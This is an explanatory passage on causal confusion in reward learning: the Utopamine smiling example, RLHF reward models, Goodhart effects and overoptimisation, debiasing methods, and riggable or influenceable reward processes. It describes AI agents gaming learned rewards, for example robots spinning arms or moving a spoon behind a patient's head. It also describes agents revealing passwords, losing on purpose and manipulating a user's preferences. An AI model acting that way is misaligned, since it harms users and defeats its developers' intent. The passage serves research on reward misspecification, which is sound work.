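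Other agents use a softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions more probability without ignoring the rest and becomes more decisive over time. In a variant of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax agents reliably found this policy in simulations if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which a softmax agent almost certainly never converges. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each action with equal probability, and learning tends to push the agent away from that policy when it gets close. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, both kinds of agent kept shifting from one move to another. Bell and colleagues have only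 simulations and a conjecture for that game.

One proposal is that agents could instead learn to predict the return of a whole policy. In Newcomb's problem this would lead to one-boxing, because the agent would compare the rows of the table. It is unclear how practical the method is. A driving policy has far more parameters than p, and the agent would have to try each candidate long enough for other drivers to notice the change and respond.

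## What people value, inferred by watching them

A taxi company can measure how long its cars take and how often they crash, but it can't directly measure what its passengers value. An agent that serves people may therefore have to infer what they value from what they do, choose or report. Correlations can distort the reward it learns this way, just as they can distort action values.

Krueger (2016), in *Problems with learning values from observation*, a short LessWrong post, gives an example with an imaginary brain chemical called Utopamine. People's happiness depends only on the amount of Utopamine in their brains and rises linearly with it. They smile only when its concentration is above 3 parts per million. An AI system observes people's Utopamine levels and faces and tries to predict how happy they will report being. Krueger argues that the system will find that smiling correlates with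 happiness and wrongly conclude that smiling partly causes it.

### The smiling example in numbers

Suppose the level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6, happiness equals the level, and everyone above 3 smiles. Smilers then have an average happiness of 4.5, and everyone else has an average of 1.5. If a photographer got everybody to smile, average happiness would stay at 3, so smiling has no causal effect on happiness, even though smilers are 3 points happier on average in the records.

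However, Krueger's observer also sees the chemical level. It could fit the equation

happiness = a + b × level + c × smile

where "smile" is 1 for smilers and 0 for others. The values a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 fit every record perfectly, and no other values do. A correct regression on exact measurements therefore gives smiling no weight, and the example as Krueger states it does not produce the mistake. The mistake appears if the observer cannot see the level, measures it imprecisely or fits the wrong kind of equation:

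| What the observer has | Weight on the level | Weight on smiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces only | – | 3.00 |
| Faces and a level reading with a typical error of 1 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| Faces and a level reading with a typical error of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Faces and the exact level | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, but happiness never falls below 2 or rises above 4 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

The middle rows follow from a calculation. Among both smilers and non-smilers, the level varies over a range of 3, so its variance within each group is 3²/12 = 0.75. If the measurement error has variance v, the regression gives the reading a weight of b = 0.75 / (0.75 + v) and smiling a weight of c = 3 × (1 − b). Smiling gets weight because it carries information about the true level that the reading misses. As with the hidden weather in the ice-cream example, observing more people makes the estimates more precise but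 doesn't remove their bias.

In the last row, the observer knows the level exactly but fits a straight line to a relationship that flattens out at both ends. The smile variable jumps at 3, in the middle of the steep part, so including it improves the fit and it gets a weight of 0.89.

Even the zero in the fourth row depends on assuming a straight line. Nobody in the records smiles at a level of 2 or keeps a straight face at a level of 5, so smiling and not smiling never occur at the same level. The records would look the same if smiling added 1 to happiness and the chemical's own contribution dropped by 1 at exactly 3. Few people would believe such a coincidence, but more records of this kind could never rule it out.

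### What the replies leave open

Several commenters thought Krueger had claimed too much, since observation sometimes does reveal causes. One of them supposed that each variable also varies randomly on its own. If the chemical causes both smiling and reported happiness, the two are then independent among people with the same level of it, like shorts and ice cream on days with the same weather. This pattern leaves three possible causal structures, as in the ice-cream example, not two as the commenter concluded. Knowing that the chemical rises before people smile or report their happiness would rule out all but the correct one.

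This reply works if the observer can measure the chemical accurately. If the readings contain errors, smilers will on average be happier than other people with the same reading, and the test will suggest a direct link that does not exist. The reply also depends on the random variation. In Krueger's original example, the level of the chemical and happiness are the same number, so smiling is independent of each given the other, and the observer could not tell whether the chemical or happiness itself makes people smile.

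Another commenter asked whether anyone who saw a hammer strike a nail, and the nail sink into the wood, would call it mere correlation. But people who watch a hammer have usually hit things themselves, so they also draw on what they learned by doing that. Timing is also less helpful with smiles than with hammers. Someone may smile entering a room and fill in a questionnaire about happiness ten minutes later. That order fits the idea that smiling makes people happy, even if the person smiled because they were already happy.

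A preference for simple hypotheses, suggested in a third reply because it solves other problems, solves only part of this one. It settles the choice between a straight line and two effects that happen to cancel at 3. It is less useful when the level is missing from the records, because "smiling adds 3" is then a shorter description of the data than "an unrecorded chemical causes both". An observer that prefers simplicity may choose the shorter description unless it has learned from other cases that hidden common causes are frequent.

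The same commenter wondered whether an AI system could become capable enough to be dangerous without learning to solve problems like this one. It probably could not if the problem is to predict the effects of its actions. But an agent could know that forcing people to smile leaves their brain chemistry unchanged and still act on a learned reward that gives points for smiles. This also answers a commenter who objected that the example concerns a causal relationship and not values. An agent that acts on a learned reward will change the features of the world that the reward gives weight to, so the weights need to be right when somebody has set those features as well as when somebody has only observed them.

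### Fitting a reward to choices

People find it hard to put a number on how good an outcome is, so developers often show them two outcomes and ask which they prefer. They usually turn the answers into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each outcome has a reward r and that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. They choose it 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Conversely, if 80 out of 100 people prefer A, the model sets the difference at log(80/20), or about 1.4. Only differences count, because adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing.

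For outcomes that the labellers have not compared, developers train a neural network r_θ to calculate the reward from features of the outcome or from its full text. The training program adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

−Σ log σ(r_θ(preferred) − r_θ(rejected))

where the sum runs over all the recorded choices. For a robot's movements, the reward of a whole recording is the sum of the rewards at each step. A second stage of training then uses the learned reward to improve a policy. When the policy is a language model, this procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

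The formula doesn't distinguish a cause of the choice from something correlated with it. In the smiling example, suppose people always prefer the happier of two lives. Half of all random pairs contain one smiler and one non-smiler, and the smiler is always happier. A reward that gives points only for smiling gets all of these pairs right and half of the others by guessing, so its accuracy is 75%. If a photographer decided at random who smiled, the reward's accuracy would be 50%.

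### When the fit has a causal meaning

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a reward fitted to recorded choices would also predict choices about new material. It treats a prompt x and two responses y and y′ as the treatment, and the person's choice L as the outcome, with L = 1 if the person prefers y. L(x; y, y′) is the choice a person would make if shown that prompt and those responses. The goal is to find its average over everyone, but the records contain only the choices of people who saw those texts.

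The two averages are equal,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′],

under three assumptions. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make on seeing those texts. There must be no hidden confounder of the texts people see and the choices they make. And the overlap condition must hold for every combination of prompt and responses.

The second assumption can easily fail when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and like answers full of jargon. A learned reward may then favour jargon for every specialised question, including those from patients. Assigning prompts at random would remove this confounding, but the learned reward would still average over people who want different things and may suit some groups badly.

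The third assumption cannot hold in practice for whole texts, because there are far too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features, such as length, tone and factual correctness. A limited set of features must contain everything that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must be possible. The first assumption fails if the observer has no record of the chemical level, and the second fails if the observer never sees a smile at a low level. Similar gaps arise with language models, because complete answers are seldom brief and answers about work are seldom informal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For instance, weaker assumptions may be enough when the data come from several different environments.

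### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict choices almost perfectly and still produce useless behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with three simulated robots. One had to move the end of its arm to a target (the Reacher task), one to feed a patient with a spoon, and one to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program used each task's known true reward to label which recording in a pair was better. The recordings came from a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action. A network learned a reward from 52,326 labelled pairs, and a robot then trained on that reward.

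| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robot's bad behaviour than to the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. In Reacher, the scores were 45 and 3.

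The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the recordings, faster joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network had given speed a small positive weight. The robot could get a large score from this small weight by spinning faster than anything in the recordings. In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower value of "spoon position minus mouth position" instead of a smaller distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The scratching robot swung its forearm in circles near the itch.

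Only some of these cases involve mistaking a correlate for a cause. Joint speed is not part of the true reward for Reacher, and removing such irrelevant features from the input greatly improved that robot's behaviour. Spoon position does matter in the feeding task, but the network learned a wrong rule for it that fitted the recordings, and removing irrelevant features did not help.

Other experiments by Tien and colleagues are closer to the case of the unmeasured chemical. When the network could not observe the food on the spoon, success in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the missing information hurt the learned reward and not the robot's ability to do the task.

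Random errors in the labels also made behaviour much worse while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, so developers who choose between learned rewards by accuracy may choose the wrong one. The held-out pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so testing on them could not show how the network would score a spinning arm. The number of pairs may also give a false impression of variety. 324 recordings can form 52,326 pairs, none of which would show an arm spinning at top speed.

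A program generated the labels in these experiments, so the results show what can happen even when the simulated people apply a fixed reward consistently. Real people choose less consistently, which probably makes the problem harder.

### When features or aims go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested their assumptions on language-model data. In one experiment, each response had scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of responses. They trained a network on only the texts and the labels. Across training sets, they varied the correlation between the two scores, then tested the network on new pairs with the same correlation as in training and on pairs with a negative correlation.

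| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

The row for 0.6 is the most realistic, because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. Suppose response A is ahead of response B by 2 points on truthfulness but behind by 1 on following instructions. The true reward is higher for B, since 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, but a network that weights both scores equally would score A higher. When the two scores rise and fall together, few training pairs contain such a conflict, so the wrong weights cause few errors until the correlation changes.

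The correlation in training explains only part of the 8.1-point drop. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points even when that correlation was zero, perhaps because pairs with conflicting scores are harder to judge. The training correlation would then account for the remaining 3.3 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that every combination of scores could still occur, so enough data would in principle solve the problem.

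Their second experiment examined the user's aim as a confounder. In one part of the dataset, people asked for help and judged how helpful the responses were; in the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmless the responses were. The aim therefore determined both the kind of prompt and the standard of judgement. Other researchers had added artificial labels to each part based on the other part's standard, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often aim and prompt matched. They also gave the network each user's aim as an input.

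When the aim fully determined the kind of prompt, the networks did well on new examples of the familiar combinations. On unfamiliar ones, such as judging the helpfulness of a response to a harmful request, their accuracy was just under 55%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy on these combinations improved as the training data included more examples of them. Giving the networks the confounder was not enough, for the same reason that adjustment fails without overlap. The result applies only to combinations missing from the training data, and the labels for those combinations were artificial, so it does not mean that existing assistants are wrong 45% of the time.

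### How optimisation breaks the correlation

A learned reward that relies on a correlation may be useful for prediction, but an agent that tries to increase the reward can destroy the correlation. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. A measure may be noisy, its link to the goal may fail at extreme values, someone may deliberately game it, or the link may not be causal. In the last case, called causal Goodhart, changing the measure may not change the goal, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains.

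An agent has learned a reward of 4.5 for a person who smiles and 1.5 for one who does not. When it meets people who are not smiling, it can either cheer them up, which raises their chemical level above 3 and takes 1 unit of effort, or ask them to smile for a photograph, which takes 0.1. Both raise the learned reward by 3, so after subtracting effort, the agent gains 2 by cheering someone up and 2.9 by asking for a smile. It asks for smiles, and these people's average happiness stays at 1.5. Once it has photographed everybody, the average happiness of smilers has fallen from 4.5 to 3.

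The agent's trials were sound, and it correctly learned how each action affected the learned reward, but the mistake was in the reward. In the records, only the chemical caused smiling. The agent added another cause, much as the experimenter's coin replaced the weather as the cause of shorts, so smiles no longer indicated happiness.

Selecting people who already smile has a different effect, because it doesn't change what makes people smile. Someone who invites only smilers to a party will get guests whose happiness averages 4.5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimisation as this kind of selection, looking only at cases where the measure exceeds a rising threshold. This describes a search among existing cases, but not an agent that produces high values of the measure by new means.

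*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, people will prefer longer answers on average, and a learned reward may increase with length. A model trained on that reward may then pad its answers, making them longer but no more informative.

They also measured what happens as optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, a large learned reward took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller networks learned from these labels, and a language model then optimised the smaller networks' rewards. The true score, from the large network, first rose and then fell. One way to optimise was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward.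 There the true score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's habits (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the learned reward. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Learned rewards with more parameters or more training data generally gave better true scores.

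Under simple assumptions, noise alone would not explain the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, and X is also normally distributed, each extra unit of learned reward raises the expected true reward by Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is less than 1 but always positive. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or another mechanism is involved.

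Causal Goodhart is only one possible explanation for a fall in true reward. Best-of-n sampling selects among answers that the original model could have written, so the fall there suggests that the link between learned and true reward fails at extreme scores. A useless action also does not necessarily lower the true reward. Forced smiles leave happiness unchanged, and would do harm only if they were unpleasant or replaced something better. In Reacher, spinning replaced reaching for the target, at speeds far outside those in the recordings, so a non-causal link and extreme values both contributed.

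### Separating causes from correlates

Several recent methods use existing kinds of data and try to stop a learned reward from relying on misleading features. They have a network compress each text into a set of numbers, and they add training penalties to separate causal from spurious information.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's version addresses confounding by the user's aim. One part of the network extracts features from the text, and two separate parts score them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another network predicts the user's aim from the features, and the training program penalises the first part when the aim is easy to predict. This discourages features that only identify the kind of prompt. The method clearly improved accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of aim and prompt, especially when the two nearly always matched in the training data. It still failed when they always matched,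 and it requires a record of each user's aim, which developers usually don't have.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a learner can recover the non-spurious features under certain conditions. In the simpler case, the developer knows a misleading attribute, such as length, and records it for each text. The method then keeps only features that are statistically independent of that attribute, which can remove too much. In the smiling example, the chemical level is strongly correlated with smiling, so a learner that followed this rule strictly would discard both the smile and the chemical level, which is the only thing that matters. Similarly, if the developer listed length as misleading, the learner could discard a feature such as informativeness.

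The second case needs many labellers but no known attribute. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of features. Every labeller must care about all the non-spurious features, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature everyone responds to would look the same as a genuine one. If length or a confident tone slightly impresses every labeller, the proof does not apply. Their experiments test only the case with a known attribute.

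*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a program that works without the developer naming any misleading attribute. It splits the numbers that represent a text into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. An extra network is used to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and training removes the information that makes this possible. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.

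Both groups tested their methods by planting a misleading clue in the training data. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually came with the preferred response. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Both groups then weakened, removed or reversed the link between clue and preference in the test data.

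| Test | Ordinary learned reward | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and colleagues, agreeing phrase, worst case | 47% | 63% |
| Ng and colleagues, shoe reviews, worst case | 31% | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues, dialogue, no planted clue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, dialogue, planted clue | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, unfamiliar dialogue, no planted clue | 59.7% | 62.3% |
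| Yang and colleagues, unfamiliar dialogue, planted clue | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The methods help most against the planted clues. The 31% for shoe reviews is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the ordinary reward must have relied on colour and size. But the accuracies of Ng and colleagues' method, 60% and 63%, are still low. Without a planted clue, CausalRM's averages for mathematics and dialogue are only 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points above those of the best competing method. Language models trained with CausalRM gave the correct final answer to 74.0% of familiar types of mathematics problem, compared with 72.5% for the best competitor and 67.8% for an ordinary learned reward.

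It is also unclear why CausalRM should separate causes from correlates. Its training objective keeps in the "causal" part information that predicts people's choices, and a misleading feature predicts them too. If the network already had an exact reading of the chemical level, the limit on information would remove smiling, because smiling would add nothing. If the reading were noisy, smiling would improve the network's predictions, and the objective would favor keeping it. Yang and colleagues offer experiments but no proof that the division is causal.

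One of their experiments is itself observational. They sort preferred answers by length and find that CausalRM's average reward hardly changes from short to long. But long and short answers also differ in other ways, and one of those differences could offset a direct effect of length. The planted-phrase test is stronger because the researchers inserted the phrase into test responses regardless of which response people preferred.

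Another remedy is to choose more carefully which recordings people compare. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal and stops. The water becomes still when the agent arrives, so a learned reward may give points for still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere. They have people rank the recordings that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a version of the task with a row of lava to cross, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mostly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. They ran each method five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method also would not help if none of the existing recordings showed an agent stopping in the wrong place.

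Even a method that perfectly separated causation from correlation would find the causes of people's choices, which may differ from what they value. Suppose an experimenter adds flattery to randomly chosen responses and people then prefer those responses more often. Flattery is a cause of their choices, so a correct causal model would include it. Yang and colleagues treat flattery and agreement as spurious because they judge that people would rather have truthful answers, a judgement that does not come from the recorded choices.

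## Experiments on what people value

According to the post that introduced the smiling example, if watching people cannot separate what they value from what merely goes with it, an AI system has to act on people before it has learned what they want. A cautious developer would prefer the reverse order, in which the system learns people's values by watching and only then gets the means to act, because a system with the wrong goals could do damage. Someone therefore has to keep the system's early actions safe without relying on its own judgement of what is harmful.

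This is more serious when an experiment changes how a person lives than when it changes only which text a paid rater reads. Researchers can also run a trial themselves and give the results to the system in training, instead of having the system run the experiment.

### Assigning prompts and responses at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard for learning a reward. Suppose medical experts are 20% of an assistant's users but write 80% of its specialised questions, and 90% of experts prefer answers full of jargon, compared with 30% of other users. Among those who ask specialised questions, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% prefer jargon. Assigning the same questions to users at random lowers that share to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%.

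The 42% figure is correct for users overall, but a developer who removed jargon from every answer because of it would disappoint most experts. To find the separate figures of 90% for experts and 30% for other users, the developer has to record which users are experts. The developer should also randomize which response appears on the left, in case raters tend to favour that side.

The main drawback of random assignment is that raters judge answers to questions they would never have asked. A patient, for example, may be unable to tell whether a technical answer is correct. The harm is usually small, but some people write prompts to provoke harmful answers, and random assignment would send some of those answers to raters who would rather not read them.

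In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, reducing the training correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following from 0.9 to zero made the learned reward 6.7 percentage points more accurate on pairs with a negative correlation, but only 1.7 points more accurate on pairs like those in training. These figures are only a rough guide because a formula supplied the labels, and the gains with real raters might be larger or smaller.

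When random assignment is impractical, developers can try to record the confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographic information and earlier conversations. Asking depends on people knowing their own reasons, and inferring their aims from personal data reduces their privacy.

### Changing one feature at a time

An experimenter can also change a single feature of a response and ask raters to compare the two versions. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer the longer of two answers in ordinary records, but only 60% prefer a padded answer to the original when the experimenter adds the same number of words. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is log(75/25) = 1.10 in the records and log(60/40) = 0.41 for the edited pairs. Length itself therefore accounts for 0.41, and the other 0.69 comes from features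 that usually accompany length, such as more information.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advocate collecting data in this way, with researchers systematically controlling the features that the model is unsure about. They also explain that one edit is not enough, because the best length differs between summaries and creative writing, so the effect of shortening depends on the prompt. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the best length, which is 100 words for a summary and 700 for a story. Cutting each from 500 words to 300 would raise the summary's reward by as much as it lowered the story's. An experimenter who averaged the two effects would conclude that length makes no difference.

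The number of edits needed to test such combinations grows quickly. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, an experimenter needs 20 edits to test them one at a time, 190 to test them in pairs, and over a million to test every combination. An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. For example, padding an answer to make it longer may also make it sound hesitant, in which case the trial measures the combined effect of length and hesitation.

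The possible harm to raters depends on which feature the experiment tests. Extra words waste a rater's time, but to test truthfulness the experimenter has to write something false, which the rater may believe. If the false statement is about medicine, someone should correct it before the rater leaves.

### Choosing questions for the information they yield

Many comparisons give a learner very little information about what people value. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the hypothesis that people value a high level of the brain chemical and the hypothesis that they value smiles. It asks people to choose between the life of a smiling person with a level of 5 and the life of an unsmiling person with a level of 1. Both hypotheses predict that people will choose the first life, so the learner could ask a thousand people and still consider the hypotheses equally likely.

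It could ask instead about an unsmiling person with a level of 5 and a smiling person with a level of 1. The hypotheses now predict opposite choices. If people choose what they value 90% of the time, one answer raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and three answers that agree raise it to 0.999. The expected information from a question is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

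where H measures uncertainty in bits, so that a fair coin toss has an H of 1. The second question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the first yields 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. A learner that selects its own questions would pick the second. Chen and colleagues' selection of recordings in the lava task, which about doubled the average return, follows the same principle.

The method can distinguish only between hypotheses the learner is already considering. If people value something else, such as being left alone, the learner's questions may never reveal it. The informative case also may not exist. Nobody in the original records smiles at a low level, so the experimenter has to describe such a person or produce one. A description takes little effort, but the answers show what people think they would prefer, which may differ from what they would say after living that way. The most informative question can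 also be the most painful, such as one about the care of a dying parent.

### Changing people's circumstances

A photographer could test whether smiling makes people happier by flipping a coin for each of 200 unsmiling people, asking those who get heads to smile, and then having everyone report their happiness. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.12, so if smiling caused the 3-point gap in the records, the trial would clearly show it without harming anyone who took part.

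Most important questions about what people value are hard to answer by experiment. To learn how much people value their work, a researcher might have to assign some of them to lose their jobs, in a trial that would take years the participants could not get back. Asking for consent protects people, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to everybody. An average effect that looks harmless can also hide serious harm to some participants and benefits to others.

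An agent that explores to raise its own return can weigh the return it loses in a bad trial against what it learns. An agent that is still learning what people value cannot rely on this calculation. If its learned reward counts only smiles, it will measure no loss from an experiment that makes people miserable while they keep smiling.

People therefore have to set the limits on such experiments. They can require consent, a right to stop and independent review, and they can forbid some actions altogether. They don't need a complete account of human values to do this, since a hospital can recognise many kinds of harm without one. The limits will also rule out some informative trials. Researchers can sometimes instead study lotteries or policy changes that someone else made for other reasons, as with the busy and free weeks of the operating theatre.

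### When the learner can steer the answer

An experiment can change the thing it measures. If a researcher keeps asking couples whether they are happy, some may begin to doubt it. The risk is greater when the questioner has something to gain from a particular answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position, which learn a reward function from people while also trying to maximize that reward. In one example, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a password, but because it earns reward when the user enters the correct one, it has an incentive to reveal the password.

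Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1, because rewards come more easily to bankers. Let h be the complete history of actions and observations, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The expected reward function under policy π is

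Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is riggable if the agent can change this average by its choice of policy. It is unriggable if the average is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's history is then only evidence about μ. In a causal graph, no chain of arrows runs from the agent's policy to the reward function.

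Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on the parents:

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process |
| --- | --- |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle row, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents in a family disagree, the result still depends on which one the child asks, so it cannot be a fact about the family.

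The middle case can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it earn the reward if the other side wins instead. The action leaves "white should win" and "black should win" each with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still takes the action, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

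An agent with a riggable process may give up reward it was certain to get otherwise. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 if it asks the father. Yet asking the father would have given more reward under either career's reward function, 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, and that for any riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does.

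### Learning what people would have said

Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened without the agent's interference. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write it itself. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, a forged note tells the agent nothing about the answer. In the notation above, a default policy π₀ supplies the histories:

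P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent asked a parent by walking to that parent's square. The father was nearer, but the default policy was to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treated whatever she would say as correct. The scores in the table use the mother's answer for both agents.

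| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

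In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because it values the money at 10 only after hearing the answer. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both. Until it asks, its reward function stays half banker and half doctor, so it values the money at 5.

The remedy still requires someone to choose the default policy, and until they do, asking the mother is no more correct than asking the father. The agent also has to estimate what would have happened, a causal question that nobody can check by observing what did happen. Armstrong and colleagues add that developers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" exactly. They also say that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers who want to correct mistakes in a learned reward later would therefore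 have to accept some risk that the agent influences the corrections.

### Preferences that change under influence

The counterfactual remedy assumes that the earlier or undisturbed answer is the right one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the person's reward function change over time. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for how someone in that state evaluates what happens. A policy influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the sequence of states different from what they would be if the system did nothing, so influence in this sense is a causal effect.

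In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates this at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the system adds up the rating Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy content are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds 100. The best policy over any period longer than two steps is therefore to convert him.

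A randomised trial would not settle whether the system should do this. Suppose a researcher showed the content to a random half of a large group of people like Bob, then asked everyone to rate it. Those who had seen it would rate it 100, and the others would rate it −100. The researcher would correctly conclude that exposure raises the rating by 200 points, but would still not know which group's rating the system should use.

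Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question:

| Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could have brought about |
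| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Some influence pays at once, and the system can do less |
| Those of one state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Those of every possible state, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

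A system that counts only a person's initial evaluations can still change their preferences, although this approach may look safest because the system seems to have no reason to cause changes it ignores. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to dislike the life. A system that follows his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

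Looking only a short way ahead has mixed effects. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive to convert Bob, because the first step loses more reward than it gains. But clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

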